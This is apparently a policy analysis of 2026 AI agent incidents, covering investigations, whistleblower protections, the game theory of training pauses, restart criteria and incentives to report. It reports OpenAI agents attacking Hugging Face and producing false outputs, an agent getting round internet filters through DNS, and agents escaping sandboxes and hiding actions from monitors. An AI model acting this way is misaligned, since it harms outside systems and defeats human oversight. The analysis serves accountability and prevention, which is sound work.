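The number of agents was news to most people. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted it with an earlier belief that one or two had been responsible. People disagree about how unusual the behaviour was partly because they counted different things. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small share found the message board. But among those that found it and were active when the attack began, joining in was normal.

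The evidence on motives is weaker than the table suggests. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish evidence of what an agent did from evidence of why it did it, and an agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why.

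Still, the agents' motive matters for prevention. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. If they had been after solutions, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by keeping solutions out of reach, but that would not have addressed their concern about the scorer.

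The two statements about falsified records are difficult to reconcile. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors read different logs, or if OpenAI meant only that no agent had rewritten an entry afterwards. The investigators found no such rewriting either. OpenAI should clarify this, because its plan for preventing another attack relies heavily on monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions.

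Neither account covers what OpenAI's employees were thinking. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticized the company's report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from its staff. OpenAI wrote that it was still conducting a separate review of how it responds to incidents in training and testing. That review concerns the decisions most likely to embarrass the company or matter in court, and OpenAI did not promise to publish it.

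### Working from the open web

Transluce could search public web records without an invitation. It chose which dates to examine and published without OpenAI's approval. The activity it found began more than three months before the period that OpenAI let METR examine.

But Transluce could not read the agents' instructions or reasoning, and it was unsure whose agents some of them were, which only a developer's logs can settle. Outside work of this kind can therefore raise useful questions for a developer, but it can't replace the developer's records. It can also check whether an investigation covered enough. METR could confirm that OpenAI's data was nearly complete for one week in July, but it took outsiders not bound by an agreement to show how much happened outside that week.

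### When the developer pays the evaluator

Irregular, the security firm involved in the incidents at Google and Meta, had a much stronger conflict of interest than METR. Developers pay it to run tests, and it hopes they will hire it again. Its own mistakes had also helped to cause the break-ins, so it was investigating itself. Attributing an incident to a faulty test setup helps the developer by drawing attention away from the model. It can also help the contractor if the developer accepts the fault as an honest mistake and renews the contract.

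Irregular blamed human error and said it had told the laboratories in late July. A contractor owes its clients that notice, and nothing public suggests that Irregular hid anything from them. But clients may not tell the public, as Google's later silence showed. A contractor that publishes a client's incident without permission will probably lose the client and may breach its contract.

A field experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays evaluators can make their reports much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) examined pollution audits of factories in Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a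 fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

An AI test is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, and few firms have the skills to run one, so randomly assigned evaluators would come from a small pool. Paying evaluators from a common fund would be easier. It would have given Irregular less reason to keep its clients happy after its mistakes, though it would not have prevented the mistakes themselves.

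### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would already know where the logs were when an incident happened, so they would not discover on a second visit that they had seen only 30% of the activity.

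Evaluators who work inside an AI company for a long time may become too deferential to it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to station examiners at the large banks it supervised. After the financial crisis it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and in 2009 he reported that its staff were too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would giving them the right to report to someone outside the company without its permission.

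In the White House accord of 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

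No law requires a developer to keep either promise. But if a developer breaks one, the Federal Trade Commission could act against it for deceiving consumers, or investors could sue over misleading statements. As far as the public record shows, neither the pledges nor the accord had produced a published audit or investigation by early October. The first real test will be whether an evaluator or auditor publishes something its host wanted left out.

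### Finding causes without assigning blame

A commenter on METR's report wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates air accidents. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, so it can criticise the regulator, whose mistakes may have contributed to an accident. It can enter an accident site, inspect records and compel witnesses to testify, but it can't fine anyone. Its task is to find the probable cause and recommend changes.

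The NTSB needs expertise from the companies involved, just as METR did, so it makes the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and others "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers help collect and interpret the evidence under the NTSB's direction, but the parties can't send lawyers or insurers as representatives. The parties may propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the analysis itself.

Federal law also bars anyone from using the NTSB's final report, including its opinion about the cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue, and they can use the facts investigators collected, such as measurements and flight data. A manufacturer therefore risks less by cooperating but can still be held liable.

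The system has weaknesses. In a review published around 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation warned that parties facing large lawsuits might try to steer an investigation. The NTSB can punish a party that misbehaves. In 2024, it was investigating why a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, and it cut off Boeing's access to information about the investigation after the company gave unpublished details to journalists. But the NTSB's legal powers could not recover missing evidence. Boeing could not find any records of the factory work on the panel, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage.

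Air accidents are also hard to hide, and operators must notify the NTSB immediately. An AI equivalent of the NTSB could make little use of its other powers unless AI companies had to notify it of incidents. OpenAI's engineers could then have explained their logs to the investigator much as they did to METR, but the investigator would have set the dates and the questions.

### How lawyers discourage written findings

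After an ordinary cyberattack in the United States, a company often has its lawyers hire the technical investigators so that legal privilege can cover the investigators' work. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about the effects of this practice.

Researchers found that after cyber incidents, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, limited their contact with the client's staff, and restricted who could see the results. Some lawyers preferred investigators who didn't already know the client's network, because a new contract looks more like legal work. Many refused to give written findings to insurers or regulators. In some cases they told investigators not to write a report, so the people who had to repair the system never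 received a full explanation of what went wrong.

Lawyers had learned this caution from the courts. In 2020 a judge ordered Capital One, a US bank, to hand over a report on a breach that had exposed the data of about 100 million people. The bank already had a contract with the investigators, and had shared their report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Sharing the report widely was good for security, but it weakened the bank's case for withholding it.

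OpenAI used a similar structure, in which lawyers retained CrowdStrike and other experts. Privilege did not stop OpenAI from publishing a detailed technical report with a list of repairs. It may matter more for CrowdStrike's own findings, which OpenAI did not publish. Readers know that CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's account, but not whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any of it.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods suggest protecting the documents a company produces while responding to an attack, whether or not a lawyer was involved. In exchange, the company would have to disclose specified evidence and analysis. Like the rules for air accidents, this would let engineers write frankly while still giving victims the facts. The difficulty is deciding which facts the company must disclose. For an AI incident, the minimum might be the prompts, the history of alerts and staff decisions about those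 alerts.

### What the law offers employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of an investigation. An employee at OpenAI, for example, would know whether colleagues had argued for stopping the tests in June or whether managers had rejected a request for better monitoring.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier AI developers who report dangers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for a report, or use a contract to prevent one, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove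 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection excludes contractors and covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a package repository and notices agents leaving messages in it might not qualify. SB 53 also sets such a high bar for a catastrophic risk that an employee who saw only the June alerts would have struggled to show that it was met. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but it is often unclear whether an AI incident is illegal.

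SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect an employee who tells a journalist or the victim. An OpenAI employee who had called Services Australia in August to warn it about the Medicare break-in would have had no protection under SB 53.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and it would protect reports of security vulnerabilities and of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not use contracts to remove these rights. The bill went to committees in both chambers and appears to have stayed there.

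### Shares and confidentiality agreements

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest over several years, and employees who leave or lose their jobs forfeit the unvested shares. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks that reporting a concern carries a 25% chance of dismissal. The engineer's expected loss from reporting is $750,000. This expected loss grows with the company's value, so employees have the most to lose when a company is preparing to go public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, left before his shares had vested, according to NDTV.

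In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the terms and was embarrassed by them. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise.

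Developers still use ordinary confidentiality agreements, and they have a legitimate need to protect their model weights and research. But an employee who isn't a lawyer can't easily tell which facts about an incident are trade secrets, so the cautious choice is to say nothing, even where a law such as SB 53 overrides the contract.

### Who reveals corporate fraud

The best evidence on whether employees speak up comes from financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The low figure for auditors is a reason not to expect too much from the White House accord.

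Of the employees who came forward and whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found it surprising that anyone came forward without a reward.

Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. This applies most often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In one sample of frauds, employees revealed about 41% of those in health care and 14% of those in other industries. This gap is large and is consistent with the size of the rewards, which averaged about $47 million for successful whistleblowers in the sample. Its exact size is uncertain because there were few health-care cases and the industry differs from others in more than its rewards.

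A reward based on fines in the new AI laws would be far smaller. Even 30% of New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be $300,000, which is less than the engineer in the example expects to lose by speaking. Other laws may offer larger rewards. The SEC pays 10–30% of penalties above $1 million to people who report violations of securities law. An Anthropic employee who knew that the company had hidden a serious incident from investors might earn more by reporting the concealment than by reporting the danger itself. The False Claims Act could also apply if a developer lied about safety to win a government contract.

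### Leaks and false alarms

Developers can reasonably object that a whistleblower who publishes transcripts could expose an unfixed flaw or help a competitor. That risk is a good reason to direct reports to officials who can handle sensitive material, as SB 53 does, and to add a confidential way to warn victims. It does little to justify keeping employees silent, because an employee with no safe channel is more likely to go to a journalist.

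False alarms are the other worry. Model behaviour is often ambiguous, and an employee who sees one odd transcript may misjudge it. Rewards could make this worse by attracting speculative claims. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no evidence in health care that stronger rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits, probably because a whistleblower earns nothing unless the case succeeds. But fraud leaves financial records that a court can check, while "dangerous behaviour by an agent" is a vaguer accusation. Officials would need technical staff to sort the reports, or they would be overwhelmed like the banking authorities in Takáts's model.

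Rewards can also tempt an employee to delay reporting, because the payment grows with the violation. The SEC discourages this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay and giving credit to people who used their company's internal channel first. A reward for reporting AI incidents would have to penalise delay more severely, because the agents may still be running while the employee waits.

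## Deciding when to stop and when to resume

A company can stop a misbehaving AI agent long before anyone knows why it misbehaved. The company then has to decide what else to stop and what it needs to know before resuming.

### What a company can stop

| What stops | Who loses by stopping | Who is at risk from carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The researcher, who loses a result | Anyone whose systems the agent can reach |
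| An evaluation | The testing team and anyone waiting for the results | Outsiders, from many agents at once |
| A training run | The company, which has idle chips and a later model | Outsiders now, and future users if training strengthens the behaviour |
| Internal use of a model | Employees who work with it | Mainly the company's own systems and data |
| A public release | Customers, investors and the company's position against rivals | The public |

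In most of these cases, as with the alert of 27 June, the company loses by stopping, while outsiders bear much of the risk of carrying on. Internal use is the main exception, because a misbehaving agent with access to the company's own files threatens the company first. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of the model that had posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

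How much a company should shut down depends on what went wrong. If one model has learned a harmful behavior, the company can withdraw that model, as OpenAI (2026) did with the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face. If the weakness is in a shared network, any capable agent might exploit it, so withdrawing one model may not be enough. A company often can't tell on the first day which problem it has, so the safest course, though also the most expensive, is to shut down broadly and restart in stages.

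### A game between two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies have each seen worrying behaviour in their models, and each must decide whether to pause training. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one company.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |
| Company continues and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, a company whose rival pauses gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing, because continuing puts it ahead. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing, because pausing leaves it behind. So each company continues, whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 1, but if both had paused, each would have got 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to pause doesn't solve it, since each would still gain by breaking the promise.

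The penalty of 2 makes pausing better in both columns (3 against 2, and 0 against −1), so both companies pause and neither incurs it. It could be a fine, a lost contract or a ban on selling the resulting model. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. A penalty of 2 would work only if they caught more than half, because at 40% it would lower a violator's payoff by only 0.8 on average, and both companies would continue.

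### Where real decisions differ from the game

Companies must decide repeatedly whether to pause. Suppose each of two companies pauses until the other cheats, then never pauses again. A company that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so it does not gain overall if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This arrangement fails if the companies can't see each other's training runs. It also fails if one of them expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, because later rounds then no longer matter to it.

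One company also usually starts ahead of the others. Suppose this leader can pause alone, avoid an accident and still be ahead afterwards, so that pausing alone is worth 2 to it instead of 0. Its rival still does better by continuing, whatever the leader does. The leader expects the rival to continue, so it pauses alone, because pausing is worth 2 to it and continuing is worth only 1.

Customers and employees who value safety can give a company a reason to pause, as a penalty would, if pausing wins or keeps enough of them. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. But customers who are waiting for a new model may discourage a pause, and outsiders can reward a pause only if they know about it.

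The game also leaves out the company's recent history. A company that has just had a public incident has more to lose from a second one, so continuing may be worth less to it than to a rival with a clean record.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August: the attack on Hugging Face, and concerns about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. At that level a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, required stronger safeguards before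 Astra's development continued at full speed.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on practice tasks. Details of the first three pauses below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How long | Stated test for restarting |
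|---|---|---|---|
| Research use of its leading models to run code or tools that could reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | From late July; restarted one task at a time | Each task is safe under the new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra | Two weeks | No pass mark; OpenAI used the time to harden its systems and extend monitoring |
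| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Incident of 20 September | Until 1 October | The gap is closed and OpenAI has done further attack tests |

OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused great cost and delay to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. But the pause was partial. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that customer-facing work continued, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. That release did not depend on the run that restarted on 28 August, which was for future versions.

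On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, linked the decision to the break-ins by AI agents. The two positions may be compatible, since a training environment can be unsafe even when the finished model has good safeguards, but the first statement gave readers little reason to expect a pause.

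### The incident of 20 September

Less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a published benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's data and looked for the answer there. It then tried to ask a public chatbot.

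OpenAI's filter blocked the direct request, but the agent found a route through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. It tested the route by asking for the capital of France, got the right answer, and sent 18 more questions, including some about how to search the live web.

The monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run was then supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Either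 this alert did not receive the top rating or staff did not follow the rule.

Mediafax adds that OpenAI then found other agents that had reached outside services through DNS. The monitors had rated some of these cases too low. Some reviewers or systems had also treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not reached an outside service.

OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, and the agent seems to have done little harm. The company still stopped all similar work on its most capable models. It also abandoned the model involved, even though its training score had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning a partly trained model is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of caution than a statement would be.

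The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it then had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October. The 11 days appear to run from 20 September, when it stopped the first run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so most of its models were probably idle for less time.

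On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back. At the start of September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so a newer version of a model can be harder to control than the previous one.

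### Do companies stop alone after all?

OpenAI announced its August pause four days after its main rival said it did not need to pause, so the prediction that no company stops alone is wrong if taken literally.

Short pauses are a weak test of the game, however, because it concerns pauses long enough for a rival to gain ground. A two-week pause in selected training probably wasn't long enough. OpenAI also stopped after its own agents had attacked another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws or more resignations. By then OpenAI may have had more to gain from pausing than from continuing, whatever Anthropic did. Axios noted that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping altogether.

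Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as self-interest, because it delayed a product that customers would have paid for. Even so, selling a model that does not stay within its limits could have cost OpenAI more than the delay. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer give up its lead for months because of a danger mostly to other people.

### Anthropic's weaker pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

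Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This outcome corresponds to the zero in the upper right of the game's table, except that here the public loses too.

The argument is reasonable if rivals would continue and are less careful. But each company can make the same argument about the others. If every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, and none is, none of them will pause. A pledge to stop whenever rivals verifiably do the same would protect Anthropic from falling behind and still allow a joint pause.

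The old pledge may also have been worth less than it seemed. No outsider could enforce it, and Anthropic removed it before it ever led to a long halt. It mainly let employees and critics hold the company to a clear standard. Now they have to argue about how large a lead is "significant", using information that is mostly inside the company. Anthropic's pause in August shows that the company will still stop some work under the weaker policy, at least for a few weeks and after an incident of its own.

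### Pressure from the White House

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. OpenAI's most capable models were paused at the time, and the company had just judged the speed Trump was promising to be unsafe for itself.

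Even without an order behind statements like these, companies can infer that they should not expect a penalty for continuing and would probably get little help if they paused and fell behind. Officials can press harder through contracts, for example by giving work to whichever supplier delivers first. But they do not always object to a delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it was slowing Astra.

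Governments can also force a stop, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5 in June. An order to a single company lets its rivals gain, just as if it had paused alone. A rule that covers every developer of similar models avoids this, and could supply the verified penalty that the game requires. Competitors may also want government approval before agreeing to a joint pause, because agreeing to hold back products can break antitrust law.

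Officials who order a company to stop should give a reason and a test for lifting the order, just as a company should when it stops voluntarily. In June, officials at first gave Anthropic no details of the threat, so the company could not know what would satisfy them.

### Writing the test before seeing the result

A company should write its criteria for resuming before it has the results, since almost any result can look good enough to people who want to restart. OpenAI partly did this in September by publishing two conditions in advance: confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses.

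The second condition set no passing standard, so OpenAI could meet it by running the tests, whatever the results. The tests revealed several ways for agents to escape. After fixing these, OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That standard may be sensible, but OpenAI published it only after it had the results, and outsiders cannot tell how difficult an escape must be to count as non-trivial.

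A stricter condition would set a number. For example, the company could require that, after the repairs, its most capable available model fail in all of 300 escape attempts. But if the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no escapes in 300 independent attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no escapes. Training can involve far more attempts than that, so the company also needs monitoring and a reliable way to stop a run.

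### Who signs, and what they check

No one whose pay or promotion depends on the release date should approve a restart. According to National Law Review, federal guidance advises companies to resume only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk, but a company's leaders usually care about the release date more than anyone. A better choice would be a safety chief who reports to the board, or a board member with technical advisers, and either would need the power to refuse. An outside evaluator could check the evidence first. OpenAI said in November that it reviews safety before each stage of a model's development, but this helps only if the reviewers can delay the next stage.

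Whoever signs needs evidence that containment works. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the October restart, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, that documentation would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Such an argument failed in the September incident. OpenAI had assumed in its case that the model could not reach the live internet, which was false, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, which was only partly true.

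Replaying the last incident, as the federal guidance suggests, is necessary but too narrow. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the ones on which agents had been tempted to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none, a large improvement on the July problem. But the September agent was doing a web search in a different environment and used a route that the test had not covered. A restart therefore also needs tests on unrelated tasks, and a drill to check that the automatic stop works and that staff know when to use it.

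Outsiders had not confirmed OpenAI's repairs when it announced that it was resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

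The company should also publish its reason for restarting on the day it restarts. OpenAI announced the October restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Part of the delay may have been justified, because the tests had revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its users needed time to install a fix. OpenAI could have kept that flaw confidential and still announced that training had resumed and which conditions it had met.

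### Signs that the schedule decided

A restart deserves suspicion if the company set the length of the pause in advance without also setting a test for resuming. OpenAI described its first August pause mainly as lasting two weeks, a length that may have been based more on a schedule than on what the company had found. However, it held back the largest run until the new requirements were in place.

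Changing the criteria during a pause is a more serious sign. In August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while it was holding Astra back under that framework. The company said it needed a broader approach, and some of the changes made its rules stricter. Readers could compare the old and new versions and check whether Astra would have passed under both.

The order in which a company restarts work can also show its priorities. If it resumes the tasks needed for a release before safety research, the release date probably mattered most. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, which counts in its favour, though nobody outside the company has published a check of the order it followed.

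The clearest warning sign is when a company resumes work before anyone has explained the AI's behaviour. OpenAI did this when it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

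## Setting rules and arrangements before the next incident

Rules that a government writes after an incident tend to focus on the company that caused it, while rules it writes beforehand have to work for any company, including one it likes. Whoever designs these advance rules needs to know how each measure would change the next company's decision about whether to report an incident.

### What each instrument does to the decision

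Under the earlier reporting test, a company reports an incident when its loss from reporting (R) is less than q(R + P), where q is the chance of exposure and P is the penalty for concealment. A government can encourage reporting by reducing the loss from reporting, making exposure more likely, or increasing the penalty.

| Instrument | Effect on the decision to report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
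| Larger penalties for concealment | Raise P | Give a law-breaking company more reason not to look |
| Safe harbour | Lowers R | Can weaken the motive to prevent incidents |
| Bar on using reports in lawsuits | Lowers R | Can leave victims short of evidence |
| Liability for harm | Raises R | Makes silence more attractive, though it also rewards prevention |
| Insurance conditions | Lower R for companies that give prompt notice | Insurers may keep what they learn to themselves |
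| Duty to monitor | Creates records that raise q | Companies can monitor badly |
| Offence of failing to prevent harm | Raises R, because a report can start a prosecution | The same as for liability, with more at stake |

Policy instruments can work against each other. Liability, for example, can discourage a company from reporting an incident. If damages add $30 million to the $50 million that the company in the earlier example would lose by reporting, the penalty needed to make it report rises from $200 million to $320 million. Courts could correct this by awarding higher damages for concealed harm. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that courts should set damages at the harm divided by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay, or five times the harm if that chance is 20%. But a judge would estimate the chance after the incident had come out, when exposure looks more likely than it did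 to the company.

Insurance could make companies record what happened in an incident, which their lawyers often discourage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. They also want insurers to share a database of incidents, and governments to make disclosure of severe incidents mandatory, because other companies can't learn from a report that only one insurer holds. But most of the risk from AI agents falls under policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers or for a company that specialises in AI cover, so they would gain from a larger market. The biggest developers may also be unable to buy enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025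 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to pay legal claims because insurers would not offer enough.

A duty to monitor affects which evidence survives. The EU's AI Act requires logs from the systems it covers to be kept for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually. Six months can also be too short for control incidents. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, about seven months later.

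### How much leniency a company would need

The company in the earlier example, with a 20% chance of exposure and a $1 million penalty, loses $10.2 million on average by staying silent. For reporting to cost less than that, a safe harbour would have to cut the company's $50 million reporting cost by about 80%.

A government probably can't offer that much. It can waive fines and keep a report out of court, but it can't waive the investigation, the repairs or the loss of customers. If investigation and repairs account for $20 million of the $50 million, as in the earlier example, a safe harbour that removed every other cost would still leave reporting about twice as expensive as staying silent.

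Raising the chance of exposure reduces the leniency needed, and a larger penalty then has more effect:

| Chance of exposure | Cut in reporting cost needed with a $1 million penalty | Cut needed with a $60 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 49% | None |
| 80% | 18% | None |

In 2008, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found evidence for both effects among US facilities that could report their own environmental violations in exchange for reduced penalties. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if the government had given them immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

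Leniency for companies that report incidents can weaken their motive to prevent them, but it need not. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that if reporting costs a company as much as staying silent would on average, an incident still costs the company as much as it did before. For a company with a 20% chance of exposure, this means cutting the cost of reporting to just under $10.2 million.

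Offering the same terms to a company whose incidents usually come out can weaken its incentive to prevent them. With a 90% chance of exposure, staying silent about an incident would cost it $45.9 million on average, so leniency would cut the cost of an incident by more than three-quarters. Without leniency, a safeguard that costs $1.5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an incident by five percentage points would reduce the company's expected incident costs by about $2.3 million a year, so it would be worth buying. With leniency, the reduction would be about $0.5 million, so the company would drop the safeguard. If each incident does $60 million of damage to outsiders even after a prompt warning, they would then lose an extra $3 million a year on average.

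A safe harbour should therefore cover only incidents that the authorities and victims don't already know about. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy, which waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits or compliance system, reports it within 21 days and before anyone else finds it, and repairs the damage. The agency can still take back what the company gained by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. Under similar terms, OpenAI would have got no leniency for the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had announced it first. OpenAI might have got some leniency for the Medicare break-in if it had written to the Australian government in August.

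### Pilots, mines, stolen data and cartels

Confidential reporting in American aviation is the usual model for a safe harbour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish them, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names before sharing them. The FAA does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

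That number shows that people use the scheme, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how many accidents the scheme has prevented. Fear of exposure probably also encouraged reporting. Michal Tamuz's 1987 study found that reports of dangerous events increased after the FAA introduced computers that detected some of them automatically.

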